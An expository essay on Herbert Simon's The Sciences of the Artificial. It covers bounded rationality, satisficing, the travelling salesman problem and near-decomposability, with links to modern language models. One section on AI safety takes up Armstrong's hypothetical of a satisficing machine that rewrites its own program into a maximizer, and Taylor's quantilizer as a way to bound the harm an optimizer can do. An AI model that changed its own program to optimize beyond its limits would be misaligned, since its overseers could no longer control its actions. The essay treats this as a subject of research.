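# Herbert Simon's The Sciences of the Artificial

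## What Simon meant by "artificial", and how the book came about

*The Sciences of the Artificial*, by Herbert A. Simon (third edition, 1996), is about whether there can be a science of designed things, which include clocks, computer programs, business firms, plans and, in Simon's view, much of human thinking. MIT Press first published it in 1969. Simon (1916–2001) started out studying how people in organizations make decisions and moved from there into economics, psychology and computing. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) traces many of his diverse ideas back to decisions in organizations. By 1954 he thought that simulating human decisions on a machine was the best way to understand them, according to *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of Pamela McCorduck's memoir of the AI pioneers. With his younger colleague Allen Newell he wrote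 the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that they presented in 1956 and that some historians count as the first AI program. He later won the Nobel prize in economics, mainly for his work on the limits of human rationality.

The book grew over 27 years. The first edition combined the Karl Taylor Compton lectures, which Simon gave at MIT in the spring of 1968, with an essay from 1962. In 1980 he gave the H. Rowan Gaither lectures at Berkeley, which he alternated with the Compton lectures in the book. For the third edition he wrote one new chapter, on other people's views of complexity.

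| Edition | New material | Chapters, as numbered in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Compton lectures (1968) and "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) | 1, natural and artificial worlds; 3, psychology of thinking; 5, science of design; 8, architecture of complexity |
| 1981 | Gaither lectures (1980) | 2, economic rationality; 4, memory and learning; 6, social planning |
| 1996 | A chapter written for the edition | 7, alternative views of complexity |

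MIT Press reissued the third edition in 2019 with an introduction by John Laird. A quotation labelled "Simon 1969" can therefore come from text written decades later. In the 1981 preface, Simon wrote that in the older chapters he had only corrected errors, updated facts and added some transitional paragraphs, but Chapter 1 now has several pages on physical symbol systems (real devices, such as computers and, for Simon, brains, that store, change and act on symbols). Those pages draw on a 1976 paper, so the first edition didn't contain them in that form.

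### Laws for things that could have been otherwise

In the preface to the second edition, Simon states his thesis that some things are as they are only because goals or purposes have moulded a system to its environment. Furcy (1999), in a student's summary of the 1969 edition, likewise reports that these things would have been different if the goals had been different. This makes them awkward to study scientifically, since a tax office or a clock, unlike a falling stone, could have been built another way and may yet be rebuilt. Simon asked how anyone can make empirical statements about such systems at all.

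Simon had run into this problem in his first field, administration. In an earlier book he wrote that administration resembles acting, where the success of a performance depends on both the play and how well the actors play it. A theory of either might be no more than advice on how to do it well.

"Artificial" was an unpromising word for the purpose. The dictionary Simon consulted offered "sham" and "spurious" as synonyms. He took the word over from the phrase "artificial intelligence", which he had not chosen and did not much like, and asked readers to hear it neutrally. On page 5 of the 1996 edition he lists four marks of artificial things:

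1. People make them, though usually without full forethought.
2. They may imitate the appearance of natural things while lacking some or much of the reality.
3. One can describe them by their functions, their goals and how they are adapted.
4. People discuss them, above all while designing them, in terms of what they ought to be as well as what they are.

Artifacts are still part of nature. An airplane obeys gravity, and Simon considers a ploughed field exactly as natural as an asphalt street. His marks of the artificial also don't separate artifacts sharply from natural things. The rest of his argument relies on function and adaptation, which fit a bird as well as an airplane, as he concedes a page later. This overlap lets him apply one method to machines, firms and minds, though it looks like a defect in a definition.

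The method begins with a goal, an artifact, and the environment where the artifact has to work. A clock's goal is to tell the time. A sundial does this well in Phoenix, less well in Boston, and not at all in an Arctic winter. Eighteenth-century navigators needed a clock that kept time on a rolling ship accurately enough to fix longitude. The Earth turns one degree in four minutes, so a clock that is four minutes off misplaces a ship at the equator by about 60 nautical miles. The ship's chronometer achieved the required accuracy with delicate features that a clock on land does not need.

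Simon calls an artifact's substance and organization its inner environment, and the surroundings in which it operates its outer environment. The artifact is the meeting point, or interface, between them. A clock, for example, needs a mechanism that withstands buffeting if it is to work at sea, but not if it sits on a mantelpiece.

### Where the limits show through

This division is useful because we can predict a well-adapted system almost entirely from its goal and outer environment. Anyone who knows that Arctic animals hunt and hide by sight, and that natural selection acts on them, can guess that many will be white without knowing how fur grows. Economists predict how a profit-maximizing firm will change its prices under a new sales tax without meeting its managers.

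The inside can vary a great deal. Simon's example is a device that counts to one thousand, which needs at least a thousand distinct states and a way of stepping from each to the next. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc has enough positions (1,080), and ten on-off switches have enough combinations (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Nobody could tell from the count alone which of the two the device contained. Programmers depend on the same fact. Groce, a software researcher who reviewed the third edition, points out that they use a library of code through its interface and ignore how it is built, and that no one could build large software otherwise.

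Successful adaptation makes a science of the artificial harder, because the better a system is adapted to its environment, the less its behavior reveals about the system itself. Simon's extreme case is the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, whose behavior shows an observer what the market demanded but nothing about how the agent thinks.

Simon's answer is that adaptation is never perfect. He gives the example of a controller for reversing a motor quickly, from a 1919 patent granted to his father Arthur. Within its range, the motor does what the job requires. When it has to reverse faster than its electromagnetic and mechanical properties permit, it lags, and the lag is information about the motor. Similarly, a bridge in ordinary use is a smooth, level surface, and the properties of its materials become visible only when somebody overloads it. In Simon's phrase, the properties of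 the inner system then "show through" (p. 12).

So there is something for a science of the artificial to discover after all, namely the ways in which a system fails to fit its task. These are not up to the designer in the way the goal is. In people, the main ones are limits on knowledge, time and computing power, and goal-directed choice under those limits is what Simon calls bounded rationality. (One consequence is satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of hunting for the best.)

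The argument has a weakness, because behavior can depart from the prediction even when no limit inside the system is responsible. The observer may have got the goal wrong. A firm that leaves its prices alone after a tax rise may be unable to work out the best price, or it may care more about keeping its customers, and an observer can't tell which from a single case. The observer could find out by pushing the system harder on several different tasks and checking whether it breaks down at the same point each time. Simon cites evidence of that kind in chapter 3. He reports that the same few limits keep turning up across chess, theorem proving and rote learning, among them a short-term memory that holds about seven familiar items, or "chunks". If the observer had only mistaken people's goals, the same number would be unlikely to appear in all those tasks.

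### Computers as things to observe

A computer seems an unlikely object for this sort of study, because people design every part of it and its physics barely matters to what it computes. Simon agrees that this makes it possible to study computers mathematically, and cites John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If three parts run in parallel and a voting device that never fails takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only when two or more parts fail together. If each part fails once in a hundred tries, independently of the others, that happens about three times in ten thousand. The calculation is the same for neurons, relays and transistors.

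Simon thought people were wrong to conclude that computer science would be a branch of mathematics. His evidence was time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once by giving each a slice of its time. Engineers in the 1960s had only fragments of theory to go on. Most of their designs had serious defects at first, and most of their forecasts of performance were badly wrong. They made progress by building systems, watching how they ran with real users, and changing them. Simon allows on page 20 that theory might have made these experiments unnecessary, but "in fact it didn't". He was happy to speak of a natural history of computers, in which they are studied the way one would study rabbits or chipmunks.

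The reason applies beyond time-sharing. Someone can know the rules that govern every part of a system and still not know what the parts will do together, because working that out may be too hard for any person. Simon makes the same point about weather prediction elsewhere in chapter 1. Forecasters know the local equations but still need a computer to work out their consequences.

Researchers now argue in much the same way about neural networks, the programs behind current AI, which learn from data by adjusting very many numerical settings called weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe their field as having turned from a mostly mathematical study of what is possible to an effort to explain and predict "the behavior of complex empirical systems". They stress that the obstacle is complexity, since nothing in training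 is hidden and an experimenter can record every weight and every update. The engineers of time-sharing were in the same position, because they had written the code themselves.

The two Simons disagree about what comes next. Herbert Simon treated building systems and watching them as the main way to proceed when there was little theory, and knew of no one who could say how theory could have taken its place. Jamie Simon and colleagues expect the experiments to lead to a mathematical theory worked out from first principles, a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. They point to partial successes, such as simple laws relating a network's performance to its size and data. They also admit that people still train networks largely by methods found through trial and error, so for now Herbert Simon's description fits everyday practice better.

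### The ant on the beach

Chapter 3 opens with the book's best-known image, an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant veers to ease a climb, goes around a pebble, stops, and moves on. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and could be mistaken for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind. The ant has only a rough sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Simon argues on pages 51 and 52 that the complexity of the path lies in the surface of the beach. Another small creature with the same home might well follow a very similar path.

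He then substitutes "human being" for "ant". People, considered as behaving systems, are quite simple, and the apparent complexity of what they do over time largely reflects the complexity of their surroundings. (Up to 1981 the wording was "a man".)

Weizenbaum (1975), the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was appalled. He objected that Simon had gone, with one stroke of the pen, from the irrelevance of an ant's microscopic details to the irrelevance of a person's whole inner environment. This overstates what Simon wrote. Weizenbaum quotes his belief that the hypothesis holds for "the whole man", but in the 1981 text, *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon goes on in the same sentence to confine the discussion to cognition, leaving "glands and viscera" aside. Simon also expected a few inner limits to show. But Weizenbaum was right that substituting a person for the ant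 is not an argument, and that the evidence behind the hypothesis came from puzzles, memory tests and similar tasks, which reveal little about grief or ambition.

Simon's second hedge changes the claim more. He proposed to count the vast store of information in people's memories as part of the environment to which they adapt. The hedge already appears on page 65 of the 1981 edition. At the end of chapter 4 in the 1996 edition (page 110), he makes the condition explicit, saying that human beings are simple provided that their environment includes the information they keep in books and in long-term memory.

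An experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot shows that this can be more than an evasion. He let chess players see a position from a real game for about five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces were placed at random, the masters did only slightly better than the weak players. Their advantage came from stored patterns, not from a much better memory overall. If they had rebuilt the random boards too, the result would have counted against Simon's view.

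Large language models are a harder case. They are neural networks trained to predict text, and they store what they learn in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If weights count as memory, and memory as environment, only a compact design and a learning rule remain inside, and the model is as simple as the ant. But the weights hold much more than facts. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas. When they suppressed it and activated the equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They conclude that simple training algorithms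 had produced mechanisms that appear quite complex.

A defender of Simon's ant argument could attribute all of that to memory, and so to the environment. But if he can do this after any finding, no discovery about a trained model could count against the argument. It also conflicts with how Simon used his terms. He defined the inner environment as the substance and organization of the artifact itself, and that plainly describes the weights once training is over. Two models can answer the same question differently, and the question can't explain the difference.

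The claim becomes testable again if one decides beforehand what counts as inside and what counts as outside. The network's design and learning rule go inside, and the training text, with whatever the network learns from it, goes outside. Different designs trained on the same text should then behave alike. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three quite different kinds of network on identical text in identical order, six copies of each. From the 80th training step on, the probabilities that the networks gave to words in new sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between designs. This comes close to Simon's case of a second creature on the same beach, although the networks were tiny by commercial standards and predicting single words is a narrow kind of behavior. *Intelligence at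 the Edge of Chaos* (2024) varied the training data instead, using patterns generated by simple rules. It found that models trained on less complex patterns often used only the current state, while those trained on more complex ones also used earlier states.

The same line also allows the claim to fail. In a controlled experiment, *The Density of Thought* (2026) trained models on sentences at seven levels of complexity, each equally common. All the models gave the complex sentences more probability than their share of the data warranted. They still did so when the simplest sentences were four times as common as the most complex. Nothing in the training text accounts for this bias, so it comes from the learner and is a limit showing through in the sense of chapter 1.

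On this evidence, Simon's "largely" is about right for small language models. His proviso, which counts memory as part of the environment, saves the claim as long as nobody later moves the boundary between the system and its environment. But the ant was an appealing example because an observer could explain its path by looking at the beach. If memory is part of the environment, the observer also needs to know every beach the ant has crossed before.

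## Satisficing: choosing when the best option cannot be found

People with limited knowledge, time and computing power still have to choose, and satisficing is Simon's account of how they do it. It is easiest to understand next to the method it replaces. In chapter 5, which goes back to the 1968 lectures, Simon describes that method, optimization, with four ingredients:

- command variables, the quantities that the decision maker can set;
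- environmental parameters, the facts about the outer environment that he has to take as given;
- constraints, the conditions that any admissible answer must meet;
- a utility function, which gives each possible answer a single score.

Optimizing means finding the values of the command variables that maximize the utility function while satisfying the constraints. Simon's example is the diet problem. The command variables are the amounts of each food, and the parameters are the foods' prices and nutritional contents. The constraints include a calorie limit, minimum amounts of vitamins and minerals, and a rule against eating rutabaga more than once a week. The utility function is the negative of the cost, so the best diet is the cheapest one that satisfies the constraints.

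A simple version has two foods. A portion of beans costs $2 and supplies 20 grams of protein, a portion of rice costs $1 and supplies 5 grams, and each has 200 calories. The least expensive diet with at least 60 grams of protein and between 1,500 and 2,000 calories is one and a half portions of beans and six of rice, which costs $9. Computers solve such problems with thousands of foods.

Chess has equally clear rules, but the method is impractical. In principle, a player could use full minimax, following every line of play to its end and working backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. But there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that followed a billion billion lines a second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

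In other cases there is no utility function to maximize. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalls studying Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. Two agencies ran them jointly and kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure this, and one manager thought of a playground as a green space while the other saw a place for supervised play.

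Simon did not object to optimizing where it works. He concedes in chapter 5 that nobody in his right mind would satisfice if he could equally well optimize.

### Setting a standard and searching

The procedure comes from Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), and chapter 2 of the book, from the 1980 lectures, restates it. Put together, they give these steps:

1. Set an aspiration level on each dimension that matters, based on what seems attainable. For a job, the dimensions might be salary, climate and prestige.
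2. Search for options and examine them one at a time.
3. Accept the first option that meets every aspiration level.
4. If none does, search more widely, and let one or more of the levels drift down until a new option or an old one passes. If good options come easily, the levels rise.

Each dimension has its own standard, so nobody has to decide how much salary a degree of sunshine is worth. The arithmetic is also simpler. In the diet example, a shopper who will settle for any diet under $10.50 can treat the budget as one more constraint and stop at the first diet that meets every constraint, such as two portions of beans and six of rice for $10. In chess, the player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position and ignores whether another move wins faster. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. There were about 10²⁴ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, and he had to examine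 fewer than 100.

Simon called the rule for adjusting aspirations "a vague principle" and didn't say how fast they should fall. He also admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine options, although that order determines which acceptable option they take. So the theory often predicts only that people will choose something acceptable. It is easier to apply to selling a house, because the seller doesn't control the order in which offers arrive.

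Another way to cope with a problem that is too hard is to simplify it until the optimum can be computed. Simon and three colleagues did this when they wanted a rule for how much a factory should produce when demand fluctuates. They assumed all the costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best rule a simple linear formula. The rule was optimal for the assumed factory but, at best, satisfactory for a real one. A manager can therefore optimize in a simplified model or satisfice in a more realistic one, and Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

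### Is satisficing just optimizing with search costs?

Suppose that options have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a searcher draws them at random from a very large pool until one meets a threshold *a*. Each draw succeeds with probability 1 − *a*, so the search takes 1/(1 − *a*) draws on average. The accepted option's quality is spread evenly between *a* and 1, so its expected value is (1 + *a*)/2. Neither figure depends on the size of the pool, whereas finding the best option would require inspecting all of it.

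If each draw subtracts *c* from the result, the expected net result is (1 + *a*)/2 − *c*/(1 − *a*), which is highest when *a* = 1 − √(2*c*). At *c* = 0.005, the best threshold is 0.9.

| Threshold | Expected draws | Expected quality | Net result at *c* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

If a calculation can pick the right threshold, satisficing seems to be a form of optimizing that includes the cost of searching, which is a problem for Simon. The economist George Stigler built a theory of search on this basis in 1961, using the purchase of a used car as his example.

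Simon had already done the same mathematics in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where a seller sets a minimum price for his house each day. The best minimum equals what he can expect to get if he refuses today's offers and sets the best minimums from then on. (The table shows the same pattern: the best threshold and its net result are both 0.9.) To compute the best minimum, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers, which Simon argues a real seller lacks. A real seller starts high, watches what offers come in, and adjusts his minimum.

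The difference matters when the searcher is wrong about the available options. Suppose their qualities actually run from 0 to 0.8. A searcher who computed a threshold of 0.9 from the wrong range and sticks to it will search forever. One who starts at 0.9 but lowers the threshold by 0.02 after every failure needs about 13.6 draws on average and accepts an option worth about 0.72, for a net result of 0.66. Someone who knew the true range would have set the threshold at 0.71 and netted 0.71. Gradually lowering the threshold achieves 92 percent of that result without estimating any probabilities, although a badly chosen step size would do worse.

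Simon later conceded, in his Nobel lecture, that aspirations that keep adapting might in the long run settle at the level an optimizer would have chosen. The remaining dispute is about how people reach that level. Simon has the better argument here, because the optimizing account assumes that the agent has already solved a harder problem than the one it faces.

### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman had a different objection, which Simon summarizes in chapter 2 (p. 29): the gap between satisfactory and best is of no great importance, so economists can go on assuming that people optimize. Friedman judged a theory by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. His objection is reasonable in the example above, where a threshold of 0.9 sacrifices only 5 percent of the highest possible quality.

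Simon replies briefly in the book that he thinks the gap matters a great deal, and he gives the argument in his Nobel lecture. People buy less of a good when its price rises, and economists often cite this as support for maximizing. But Gary Becker, himself a defender of the classical theory, had shown that many other decision rules lead to the same result, because a higher price shrinks what people can afford, so the result can't show that anyone maximizes.

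Simon also thought his approach could explain executive pay with fewer assumptions than the maximizing approach. Top executives' pay rises with the logarithm of company size. He derived this from one assumption, that custom fixes the ratio between a manager's pay and that of his immediate subordinates. If every manager has five subordinates and earns one and a half times as much as they do, a company 25 times as large has two more layers, and its head earns 2.25 times as much. The maximizing explanation needed special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed.

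Friedman's objection mostly holds for broad predictions about prices, because the Becker result implies that the choice of theory often makes no difference to them. The objection fails for anyone who wants to know how a firm makes its decisions, or to improve them. Simon pointed out that researchers can observe people deciding rather than infer everything from market totals.

### The fifty-city tour

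The book's best-known example of an optimum that cannot be found is now out of date. It is the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest route. Simon states on page 120 of the 1996 edition that no known algorithm can solve this for, say, fifty cities with a tolerable amount of computing. There are about 3 × 10⁶² different round trips through fifty cities, which is too many to try them all.

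But George Dantzig, Delbert Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson of the RAND Corporation had found the shortest tour of 49 cities in 1954 and proved that it was the shortest, as the encyclopedia article *Traveling Salesman Problem* recounts. The claim was doubtful in 1969 and plainly false in 1996, when the third edition came out, because Discover (1993) had already reported a solution for 3,038 points.

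The record is now 85,900 points, from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. The program Concorde solved it in 2005–06, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, and Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) certified the solution in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*. Smaller problems have become trivial. A desktop computer found an optimal walk over 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds, according to Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*.

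Simon mistakenly treated the number of routes as a measure of the problem's difficulty. The program Concorde finds the shortest tour without listing the routes. It gives each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, allowing fractions, and requires the values at each stop to add up to 2, for one way in and one way out. It then multiplies each link's length by its value and finds the smallest total these rules allow. Every tour fits the rules, so no tour can be shorter than this total. Concorde raises this lower bound by adding rules that all tours obey but the current fractional answer breaks. When that stops working, it splits the problem into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and discards any branch whose bound is no shorter than the best tour found so far. The best tour is proved optimal once no remaining branch could contain a shorter one.

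Satisficing remains useful even when the best option can be found. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the search for the shortest tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, a problem solved in 2025. Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in heuristic methods, found a tour within an hour that was 0.09 percent longer than the shortest. The next day he found the shortest one, though nobody yet knew it was the shortest. The whole computation took three months and about 44 years of processor time. Helsgaun's tour also helped with the proof, because a good known tour lets the program discard more branches.

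Concorde is still not guaranteed to find the shortest tour quickly on every map. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs problems on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially, even though the lower bound is very close to the length of the shortest tour. Proving that a tour is nearly the shortest can take far less computation than proving that it is the shortest. Methods that are fast on every map have much weaker guarantees. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that a 1976 method guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the length of the shortest, provided that no detour is shorter than the direct way. In 2020 researchers reduced the 1.5 by 1/10³⁶.

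So Simon's general argument survives in a weaker form. For many well-defined problems the optimum can be found, though only with a lot of computation, and the range of such problems keeps growing. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved optimality for three open problems from a standard test library in 11 to 34 minutes each. Whether to satisfice therefore depends partly on whether the optimum is worth the computation needed to find it, which is closer to Stigler's view than Simon would have liked. His argument is stronger where there is no agreed score to maximize, as in Milwaukee, where a faster computer could not have settled for the two managers what a playground was for.

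### Optimal programs for limited machines

Some AI researchers accepted the limits on computation that Simon described but still sought an optimum. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) defined bounded optimality as a property of programs. Of all the programs a given machine could run, the bounded-optimal one does best on average across a given range of tasks, with its computing time counted against it. Such a program may still make poor decisions in individual cases.

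Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies a similar idea to psychology. Researchers work out which mental strategy would make the best use of limited time and computing power, then compare it with what people do. For instance, people who estimate a number by adjusting from a starting guess tend to stop too close to that guess. This can be sensible if each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate only a little.

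Simon's reply to Stigler applies only partly to both approaches, because a designer, a researcher or evolution works out the best strategy instead of the agent. Simon allowed for this in 1955, when he wrote that comparing two decision procedures usually requires a broader standard of rationality that covers both. But human designers have limits too, and for most real tasks nobody can search through all the programs a machine could run.

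### When optimizing is the danger

Simon proposed satisficing because optimizing was impossible, but AI safety researchers have proposed it because they worry that optimizing might be possible and dangerous. A utility function that people write down usually omits something they care about, and a powerful optimizer may find the action that scores highest precisely because of the omission. Better computers increase this risk, even as they weaken Simon's reason for satisficing by making optimization more feasible.

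Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2011 that giving the machine a target and letting it stop there might not help. He imagined a machine whose target is an expected nine paperclips. It could meet the target by being 90 percent sure of having made ten, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer, which would make at least nine in expectation. The satisficing rule allows either option.

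Armstrong's argument shows that the rule permits the dangerous choice, but not that a satisficer would make it. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, and it may well find the option of making ten paperclips before that of rewriting its own program. The choice depends on the order of search, which Simon had not specified.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) fills that gap. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human would take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by the utility function and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This bound applies to any measure of harm that can't be negative, including harms that nobody thought to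 put in the utility function. If humans would cause a certain disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand.

The searcher in the worked example is a quantilizer. He draws options at random and takes the first at or above *a*, which is the same as picking at random from the top 1 − *a* of the pool. With a threshold of 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and he expects to make ten draws. Ten is also the largest factor by which his selectiveness can multiply the expected harm. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases expected quality by 0.045 and raises that factor to 100. Simon's rule that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful would therefore make a machine that searches this way less safe.

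The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. It also covers only a single choice. If a machine quantilizes each of many steps separately, the factor by which risk can increase can multiply with each step. Even a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may be too much if the possible disaster is bad enough.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested a milder use of the idea on language models. The researchers first checked whether a threshold for harmlessness made sense. They had a small model, Zephyr-7B, write 20 answers to each prompt, scored the answers with a separate model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless. The researchers then built a method that steers a model while it writes, without retraining it. For each possible next word or word fragment, the method estimates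 how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be. It favors helpfulness and gives harmlessness extra weight only as far as the threshold requires. On a safety dataset, GPT-4 rated this method's answers at least as helpful as the alternative 22.3 percent more often than those of the leading earlier method, which combines the goals into one weighted score.

This has the same form as Simon's diet problem, with helpfulness in place of cost and harmlessness in place of vitamins. The method still maximizes one goal, and its threshold applies to an average, so individual answers can fall below it. Like the quantilizer, it penalizes moving too far from what the original model would have written, but a large enough gain in estimated helpfulness can outweigh the penalty.

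## Near-decomposability: why complex systems are built from semi-independent parts

Satisficing gives people with limited computing power a rule for when to stop searching, but it helps them much less if every option depends on many details that all affect one another. Simon thought such cases were rare, because most complex systems consist of parts that people can study, build or repair almost separately. He argued this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which began as a talk to the American Philosophical Society and is the oldest chapter of the book.

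Simon used "hierarchy" to mean a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to some lowest level. No part has to command another, so a book with chapters, sections and sentences is a hierarchy, as is a galaxy or an animal's body. Recording who interacts with whom in a society reveals its subsystems. The paper gives one argument about how such systems form and another about how they behave.

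### The two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops to answer the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

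Simon supposed that each added part carries a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption, and estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. He combined three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and Tempus only one.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus finishes about 44 attempts in a million and Hora nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each finished assembly.

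Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

An exact count gives about half of Simon's ratio. If *p* is the chance of an interruption as each part is added, a watchmaker must add ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p* parts on average to get *n* in a row. Tempus therefore adds about 2.3 million parts per watch, while Hora adds about 10.6 for each subassembly, or 1,170 for all 111. Simon mistakenly counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten reach the full ten parts. The correct ratio is just under 2,000, which still easily supports his conclusion.

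Hora's advantage depends far more on how often the phone interrupts the work. With one interruption per 1,000 parts, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions to finish a watch and Hora about 1,120. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster because Hora also has to join his subassemblies.

Simon applied the parable to evolution, which has no watchmaker. Parts come together by chance, and stable combinations last long enough to become parts of something larger. He warned against taking the numbers seriously, but he thought the parable explained why hierarchies are so common, since of all possible complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

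His second example is about problem solving. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The clicks help this much only because the dials are independent. If turning one dial changed the correct settings of the others, the clicks would be nearly worthless. Means-ends analysis, Simon's account of how people solve problems by removing one difference at a time between the current state and the goal, relies on the same kind of independence.

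### Heat in a building

The argument about behavior comes from a 1961 paper that Simon wrote with the economist Albert Ando. They imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose someone writes the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles in a square table, or matrix, and lists cubicles in the same room next to each other. The large numbers then form blocks along the diagonal, and all the others are small or zero. Simon called a system with such a matrix nearly decomposable: its parts interact strongly inside subsystems and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. Simon and Ando proved two propositions about these systems:

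1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way, for example through their average temperature.

For example, suppose rooms A and B have two cubicles each. For each degree of temperature difference, heat flows at a rate of 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 between facing cubicles in different rooms.

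| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 10° | 20° | 0° |
| 3 | 19.73° | 19.68° | 10.32° | 10.27° |
| 200 | 15.09° | 15.09° | 14.91° | 14.91° |

The difference within each room starts at 20 degrees and shrinks as e^(−2t). The difference between the room averages starts at 10 degrees and shrinks as e^(−0.02t), a hundred times more slowly. At t = 3 the cubicles in each room are within 0.05 degrees of each other, while the rooms are still 9.4 degrees apart. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures. At t = 200 the rooms differ by only 0.18 degrees.

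The average temperature in room A never depends on how heat is distributed within room B. If both of B's cubicles had started at 10 degrees, instead of 20 and 0, A's average would have followed exactly the same path. But if heat also flowed between the rooms at a rate of 1, temperature differences within and between rooms would shrink equally fast, so the rooms would not settle before the building did.

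Simon thinks near-decomposability is why scientists can treat very complicated things as simple units. Someone studying how two large molecules interact can usually ignore how each atomic nucleus in one affects each nucleus in the other.

### Objections

The parable assumes that stable subassemblies exist. Hora already has a design in which ten parts hold together, and Simon doesn't explain where Hora got it. Simon has a good answer for physics and chemistry, since atoms and molecules are stable. For other systems, someone has to show that the intermediate forms could have survived alone.

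The watchmaker argument also doesn't establish near-decomposability. It shows that it helps if subsystems can hold together on their own during construction, but not how strongly they interact afterwards. The gears of a running watch all turn together, however Hora assembled them. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer survive outside the cell. Simon wrote that "hierarchies have the property of near-decomposability" (p. 477 of the 1962 paper), but he supported this with examples and didn't derive it.

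Simon also suggested that the world may look hierarchic only because people can't understand, or even notice, the parts that aren't. He thought his evolutionary explanation was at least half the truth, but he didn't pursue the question further.

Measuring near-decomposability in real systems involves some judgment. Simon cited the flow of goods between industries as a nearly decomposable system, but had to make an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most industries. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that the matrices of real complex systems often don't divide into separate blocks. Yang therefore splits the matrix into several, each containing interactions of similar strength. The analyst chooses where to split it, so two analysts could find different hierarchies in the same economy.

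The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, agreed with Simon that complex systems need hierarchy but called near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. The heat-flow equations are linear, and adding a single threshold can make them inadequate. Suppose cubicle B2 contains an alarm that goes off at 12 degrees. If no heat passed between the rooms, B2 would settle at 10 degrees and the alarm would not go off. With the weak link, it goes off at about t = 26, and the equations don't describe how people respond. Cilliers's objection therefore limits how far the Simon-Ando result can be extended, though it doesn't show that such thresholds are common.

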